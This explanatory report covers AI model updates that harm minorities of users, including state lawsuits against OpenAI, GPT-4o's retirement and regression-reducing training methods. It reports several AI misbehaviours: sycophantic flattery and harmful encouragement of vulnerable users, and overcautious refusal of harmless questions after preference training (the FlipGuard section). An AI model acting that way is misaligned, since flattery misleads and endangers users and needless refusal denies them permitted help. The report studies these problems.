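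In December 2025, 42 attorneys general had already written to OpenAI and other AI companies about sycophancy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The letter, as published by the Iowa Attorney General, defines sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. A company that chose its models purely by user satisfaction would be selecting for this behavior.

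Florida alleges that ChatGPT causes substantial harm that users can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. This closely follows the federal test for an unfair business practice, under which OpenAI could answer that the benefits to other users outweigh the harm. That defense is much weaker against a claim of deception. If OpenAI misled parents about safety, it can't excuse this by showing that most customers were satisfied.

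OpenAI's response relies partly on averages and majorities. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's statement that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures suggest that most teenagers use it sensibly, but they are little evidence about the few whom the states describe. OpenAI also points to its safeguards for teenagers, break reminders and outside experts, and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

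The Florida case has so far been about which court should hear it. OpenAI wanted to keep it away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. The eight later cases are in separate state courts, which may reach different conclusions.

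Two larger states, Texas and California, have also sued OpenAI. Texas alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

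If the states win, companies could become more careful about sycophancy and safety claims. But the states are challenging how OpenAI designed and advertised ChatGPT, so the cases may not settle what a company owes to users left worse off by an otherwise harmless update.

### Losers the law doesn't cover

Most minorities among a model's users share no protected trait. The table shows how the two European protections would apply to four people whom a model change leaves worse off.

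| Person | Indirect discrimination | Article 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker of a dialect common in one ethnic group | May apply | Applies if she is a consumer and the harm is more than minor |
| Developer whose software stops working | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, because she uses the model for business |
| Patient whom a hospital's model ranks too low | Applies only if the harm falls mainly on a protected group | Doesn't apply, because he has no contract for the model |
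| Subscriber who misses a warm chatbot | Seldom applies | May apply, if a court counts the lost warmth as more than minor harm |

Some vulnerable users have a protected trait. For example, a person with a long-term psychotic illness may count as disabled. But to bring a claim, she would need evidence that the new model is worse for people with her condition, and the company may never have collected that evidence.

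Regulators such as the FDA fill part of the gap for medical models, but general-purpose chatbots have no comparable review before each update. Suppose the 100 users made worse off in the running example are Americans with unusual writing habits, spread across every ethnic group, age and sex. If the company has made them no promises and hasn't lied to them, it can probably make the change lawfully, even if each of them loses 12 points and average welfare falls.

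## Ways to spare the minority: old versions, personal settings and compensation

Much of the conflict between a majority and a minority disappears if they don't have to share a model. A chatbot's replies to one user take nothing from anyone else, so a company can leave some people on the old model and move the rest. But a hospital that ranks patients for 100 places on an alert list has to score them all with the same model, or it can't compare the scores. A company also shouldn't keep a model for users who like it if the model leads them to harm other people.

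The usual obstacle to keeping an old model is cost, since each extra model takes up hardware and staff time. In the first row of the running example, 900 users gain 1 point of welfare each and 100 lose 5 each. Keeping the old model for those 100 saves 500 points, so if a point is worth $1, it is worth spending up to $500 to keep it. The limit rises to $800 if they would lose 8 points each and $1,200 if they would lose 12.

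### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested, and within days chief executive Sam Altman said that paying customers could keep GPT-4o. He added that OpenAI would watch how many people used the model to decide when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Free users who were attached to GPT-4o therefore had to start paying or do without it.

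On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other old models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had earlier restored GPT-4o because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models. Their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. With these settings available and only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day, OpenAI wanted to "focus on improving the models most people use today".

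That is an argument from the majority, and the 0.1% figure supports it less than it seems to. OpenAI didn't say which users it had counted. If it counted everyone, most couldn't have chosen GPT-4o because they weren't paying. If 5% of users pay, 0.1% of all users is 2% of paying users, and if each of them opened GPT-4o only one day in three, about 6% of paying users still relied on it. The figure also leaves out anyone who stopped using ChatGPT in August. It suggests that most people who could choose GPT-4o preferred something else, but it doesn't show how much the others stood to lose.

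Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is about 100,000 people by Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate, which assumes 100 million daily users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the true number may be several times higher.

Some of these users had a practical complaint, while Wu found that others had lost a companion. The users Quiroz-Gutierrez describes found GPT-5.2 colder, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged such relationships. Some tried to build their own copies through the API, the paid connection that lets outside software use OpenAI's models. For them, a "Friendly" setting on a different model was no substitute. The settings also offered little stability, because on 11 March OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, one of the two models that the protesters' feedback had shaped.

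### The retirement of GPT-5.6

*OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026) reports that OpenAI will retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December 2026 and make GPT-6.2 Sol the default. Users are protesting again. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of the old model consider its replacement inferior. These reports don't show how many people object or whether their work has suffered, but they make it harder to treat the GPT-4o protest as a one-off.

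OpenAI now gives longer notice before retiring a model. It removed GPT-4o in August 2025 as soon as the replacement arrived, and in 2026 it gave GPT-4o's users 15 days' notice. *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (Jin, 2026) reported GPT-5.5's retirement 27 days before it took effect, and Blake's article on GPT-5.6 appeared 29 days ahead.

### When the old model is riskier

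GPT-4o is a hard case because its replacement seems safer. Clinicians found that GPT-5 gave far fewer undesirable replies in conversations with people in crisis. A user who mourned GPT-4o clearly preferred it, but her welfare may have been at risk.

That preference is better evidence of a user's welfare if the user is a stable adult than if the model is reinforcing their delusions. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people who are socially excluded or neurodivergent might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. Taking the model away can also harm users. Johnson expected some to lose a support system and grieve as they would for a friend.

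Concern for the people with the most to lose can also count against the users who protest when an old model is withdrawn. Suppose 1,000 people still use the model. Withdrawing it would reduce the welfare of 990 of them by 1 point each and spare the other ten a crisis that would reduce theirs by 20 points each. The users would vote 990 to 10 to keep the model. Adding up welfare also favors keeping it, since withdrawal would take away 990 points and save only 200. But Scanlon's rule of comparing people one at a time favors withdrawal, because no one's loss of 1 point is as serious as a crisis.

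The answer also depends on how bad the grief is. If each of the 990 users loses 5 points when the model is withdrawn, their losses are serious enough to count under a principle like Voorhoeve's, at least if it ignores only claims smaller than a sixth of the largest. Their combined loss of 4,950 points then outweighs the 200 points for the ten crises. Neither Wu's posts nor Johnson's remarks measure the users' loss, and nobody knows how many crises the withdrawal prevented.

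With so much uncertainty, a gradual withdrawal seems better than either extreme. A company could close the old model to new users, warn existing ones about the risk, and switch a conversation to the safer model when the user shows signs of a crisis. But detectors for rare conditions raise many false alarms, and a distressed user would lose the familiar personality just when she most wanted it. A company with strong evidence that the old model was causing crises should withdraw it faster.

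In its January notice, OpenAI gave low use and better alternatives, not safety, as its reasons for retiring GPT-4o. Those are much weaker grounds for overriding an informed adult's choice than a risk to her health. The company also kept the model available through the API, where people who rebuild a companion may have fewer safeguards than they had in ChatGPT.

### Training a new model to keep old successes

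A company that can't keep the old model can try to reduce the number of new mistakes its replacement makes. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this when a company adapts a general language model to a particular task by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. When the general model changes, the company has to train a new adapter, and some answers that used to be right become wrong.

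MUSCLE starts from the new adapter and trains it further. At each word or word fragment in the training text, it checks the adapted model's best guess. If the guess is right, training pulls the model towards the new version's predictions. If it is wrong, training pulls the model towards the old version's:

loss = average of [*m* × KL(old, trained) + (1 − *m*) × KL(new, trained)]

Here *m* is 1 when the guess is wrong and 0 when it is right, and KL measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The table compares MUSCLE with an ordinary update. "New errors" is the share of all questions that are negative flips.

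| Update | Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, MUSCLE | New errors, ordinary | New errors, MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | Choosing how a passage continues | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | Choosing how a passage continues | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | School mathematics | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | School mathematics | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

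MUSCLE worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. In the last row, the old model had solved only 3.4% of the problems, so imitating it did more harm than good. Elsewhere, MUSCLE usually made the model more accurate as well as more consistent, perhaps because it combines what both versions have learned. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that it might also pass on the old model's biases, but they didn't test for this. It doesn't cover updates that change how a model divides text into fragments, as the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3 did.

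*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses cases where training a model on people's preferences makes it worse at things it used to do well. Such training can make a chatbot so cautious that it declines harmless questions it used to answer, such as "What are the toughest questions in the world?" The method looks for signs during training that the model is doing worse on an example than it did before. It adds a penalty for moving away from the earlier model only when it finds them, so it leaves improvements alone.

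With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, one common training method made 39.9% of replies to a general set of prompts worse than the earlier model's. FlipGuard cut this share to 31.9% and raised the share of better replies from 35.4% to 45.9%. On a set of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, FlipGuard reduced the share of worse replies from 32.2% to 28.3%, but the share of better ones also fell, from 50.0% to 44.1%. That drop is uncertain, because the share of better replies to the same prompts rose slightly under two other automatic judges. Zhu and colleagues used models as judges for all of these figures, and people might have judged the replies differently.

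Both methods reduce the number of new errors without accounting for who is affected, so the remaining errors could still all fall on one small group.

### Protecting the group that would lose most

Bertran, Martinez and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility*, compare each group's results with its own results under the old model. Their method trains the new model *h* to minimise:

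max over groups *g* of [*L*_g(*h*) − *L*_g(old)]

*L*_g is the average error for group *g*, so training concentrates on whichever group has improved least or worsened most. In practice, every group keeps at least a small weight.

One of their tests used photographs of celebrities, which a model had to classify as showing blond hair or not. The researchers divided the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender. They trained the old model on 40% of the data, then retrained it after adding the remaining photographs from only one group, as might happen if a company collected new data unevenly. They repeated this for each group and averaged the results:

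| Way of updating | Worst change in any group's accuracy | Best change in any group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the average error | −4.7 points | +7.9 points |
| Minimise the error of the worst-served group | −7.9 points | +53.1 points |
| Compare each group with the old model | −1.5 points | +24.2 points |

The last two rows show the difference between helping those who are worst off and sparing those who would become worse off. The old model was right for only 37% of the worst-served group. Training that put this group first produced a very large gain for it, but another group lost 7.9 points. Comparing each group's results with its results under the old model kept the losses small but gave up more than half of that gain. When one group starts so far behind, the other groups' better results under the old model are a poor reason to protect them from every loss.

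The protection was also less reliable on other data. In a test with pictures of birds, the worst change was −3.6 points, compared with −3.7 for ordinary retraining. Bertran and colleagues also needed group labels for the training photographs, and a company may not have such labels for its users.

### Sending risky questions back to the old model

A company that can afford to run both models could use the old one only for questions that the new one is likely to get wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested this by sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. The researchers identified these questions using either the new model's confidence or how far the two models' predictions differed.

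The better of the two signals caught 40% of the new errors in one test of school mathematics and about 30% in two tests of programming. But only one of the three showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of the 164 problems in that test. The researchers also chose the signal after seeing the results, which a company couldn't do with live questions.

The gains are small because most updates correct more answers than they break, so a signal that only detects change sends more good answers than bad ones back to the old model. Comparing the models' predictions also means running both on every question, which removes much of the saving from using the old model on only 10% of them.

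When a company knows which users are worse off with a new model, letting them go back to the old one can work better than sending individual questions back to it. If a new speech-recognition model is worse for speakers of one dialect, they can choose the old one in their settings. The company doesn't have to predict each error, but it does have to tell them about the option.

### Different answers for different groups

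Keeping an old model helps only people it served well. A company can also train one new system to respond differently to different groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method for this called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF).

Training a separate model for each group fails when groups overlap. A retired nurse who speaks a dialect belongs to at least three groups but can get only one reply. Training a model for every combination of groups isn't practical either, because 20 groups can produce more than a million combinations, most with hardly any data.

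GLHF keeps one "specialist" per group, which is a set of probabilities for giving each possible reply. It learns from one comparison per user:

1. It identifies the user's groups and blends their specialists, giving more weight to some than to others.
2. It shows the user two replies, and she picks one.
3. It shifts each of her groups' specialists towards the reply she picked.
4. It gives more weight to specialists that would have done better than the blend, and less to those that would have done worse.

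The finished system averages the blends from every round of training. A new user gets a reply based on her groups and doesn't have to compare anything first.

Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, every named group gets the same worst-case guarantee on distortion that the best single policy can give the whole population. The guarantee is much better for a group whose members share a favourite reply, because distortion then approaches 1, the ideal value when everyone in a group gets the same treatment. The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as a group gets smaller. For the same precision, a group that makes up 1% of users needs roughly 100 times as many comparisons in total as a group that includes everyone.

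The researchers tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six groups: everyone, plus groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, then measured how well each method served people it hadn't learned from.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 |
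| Coffees served almost at random, with no training | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-served group could have had 28% more welfare under the best single policy for that group. With GLHF, it could have had only 8% more. The two methods that treated everyone alike met the satisfaction criterion because they raised average welfare compared with no training, but they lowered welfare for several minority groups.

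Choosing among four coffees is much easier than writing a reply. Brodkey and colleagues also picked the groups by judgment after looking at some of the data. In a second test, with six answers to why the sky is blue, distortion for the worst-served group was 1.07 with GLHF and 1.36 with Nash learning. Those ratings came from a language model playing different people. GLHF also compares each group's result with the best that group could have had from a single policy, not with the old model. A group could therefore get close to its best available result and still lose from the change if the old model offered something the new one can't.

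### Personalisation and its dangers

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) goes further and proposes adapting the model to each person. A personalised model can give direct answers to people who want them and careful qualifications to people who prefer those. Gârbacea considers this a Pareto improvement, because people with minority tastes gain and nobody else loses. Personalised models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones on a benchmark of personal writing and prediction tasks.

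Gârbacea makes two arguments for personal models even when most users are already satisfied: satisfaction figures hide the people an average model serves badly, and even satisfied users can't know how much better a personal model would be. The first argument is stronger, since a company could run a trial to test the second.

Personalisation can make flattery worse, because a model that can tell users apart can give susceptible ones harmful encouragement, as Williams and colleagues found in their simulations. Gârbacea acknowledges that a detailed profile would make manipulation easier, and that a model which always suits its user could trap her in her current opinions. The proposed answer is to limit what a company may personalise:

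- *Style, tone and level of detail:* the model can adapt freely.
- *Sensitive subjects and vulnerable users:* it can adapt if users can see and control what it does.
- *Facts, safety and harm to other people:* it must treat everyone alike.

This division is imperfect because tone can affect people other than the user, as Cheng and colleagues' study of quarrels showed. A user who sets her chatbot to "supportive" may not realize that she has also changed the advice it gives about her sister. A company should therefore test whether its chatbot still disagrees with users who are wrong when it is on its warmest setting.

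Profiling is another drawback, because a model can infer someone's politics, health or sexual orientation from preferences that look harmless. A setting users choose themselves reveals much less than a profile the company builds from their conversations, but it helps only people who find it and know what they want.

Personalisation can also make a group worse off by accident. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023) studied medical models that use group characteristics such as age and sex. They found that some groups got less accurate predictions than they would have from a model that ignored those characteristics.

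An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose four groups of patients are equally large, and the risk of a complication is 25% for older men, 15% for younger women, and 10% for both younger men and older women. A general model that ignores age and sex predicts 15% for everyone, which is right for younger women. A simple personalised model makes one adjustment for age and another for sex. Young people and women both have below-average risk, so the model lowers its prediction for younger women twice, to 10%. Its average squared error is a third lower than the general model's, but younger women get a worse prediction after giving the hospital more information about themselves. The hospital can avoid this by comparing the two models for each group and using the general one wherever it is more accurate.

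### Notice, access and money

When a company can't prevent a loss, it may still be able to reduce it or pay for it. The main options repair different losses and put the cost on different people:

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it can't repair | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Work that users can redo in time | Anything the new model does worse | Mainly the users who do the work |
| A period with both models | Sudden disruption and untested replacements | Losses that continue after it ends | The company, or all customers through prices |
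| Continued API access | Software built on the old model | Losses of people who lack the skill or money to use it | The developers who use it |
| Refund | Money paid for a service the customer no longer wants | Lost work and attachment | The company |
| Paid compensation | Costs such as rewriting software | Grief and damage to health | The company, or users who gain |

OpenAI offered these remedies unevenly when it retired GPT-4o. According to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, individual subscribers kept the model for 15 days after the announcement, while business and education customers kept it for 64 days, until 3 April, inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks). Developers kept access through the API, and OpenAI promised them notice before ending it. Users kept their old conversations, but a newer model would continue them.

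Businesses arguably need longer, since many people may depend on one tool and a company needs time to test a replacement. But an individual who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year may have lost more than an office that used it to summarise meetings. Business customers got the extra seven weeks regardless of how much each stood to lose.

Notice is most useful if the replacement is already available, because developers can then run their own tests on both models and report new errors while the company can still fix them. Keeping the old model available through the API gives developers more time, but they will still have to switch if the company eventually shuts it down. API access is a poor remedy for most users who are attached to the old model, because they would have to build their own chatbot and pay for each message.

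A refund costs the company little and is fair to someone who paid for a year in advance. European consumers may have a right to cancel without charge after a harmful change, but cancelling does little for a person who wanted the service to stay as it was.

Under compensation, the winners would pay for the minority's losses. If each point is worth $1, each of the 900 winners would have to pay about 56 cents in the first row of the running example and 89 cents in the second. In the third row, each would have to pay about $1.33, which is more than the $1 they gain, so the company would have to cover the difference or drop the change.

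Real losses are harder to price, and if the company paid people for missing the old model, anyone could claim to miss it. The company could address this by offering each user a choice between keeping the old model for a year and taking a credit to switch now. Those who would lose little will tend to take the credit, and the company can count the rest to see how many people still need the old version. This works best for developers, who can put a price on their time. For a user who is grieving or unwell, a slow transition and help finding other support would probably do more good than money.

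Whichever remedy it chooses, the company should bear more of the cost if it encouraged people to rely on the model.

If a hospital's new risk model ranks a patient too low, he can use hardly any of these remedies, and a payment may come too late. The hospital has to protect him before the change, by testing the model on patients like him and by still letting doctors approve treatment on their own judgment.
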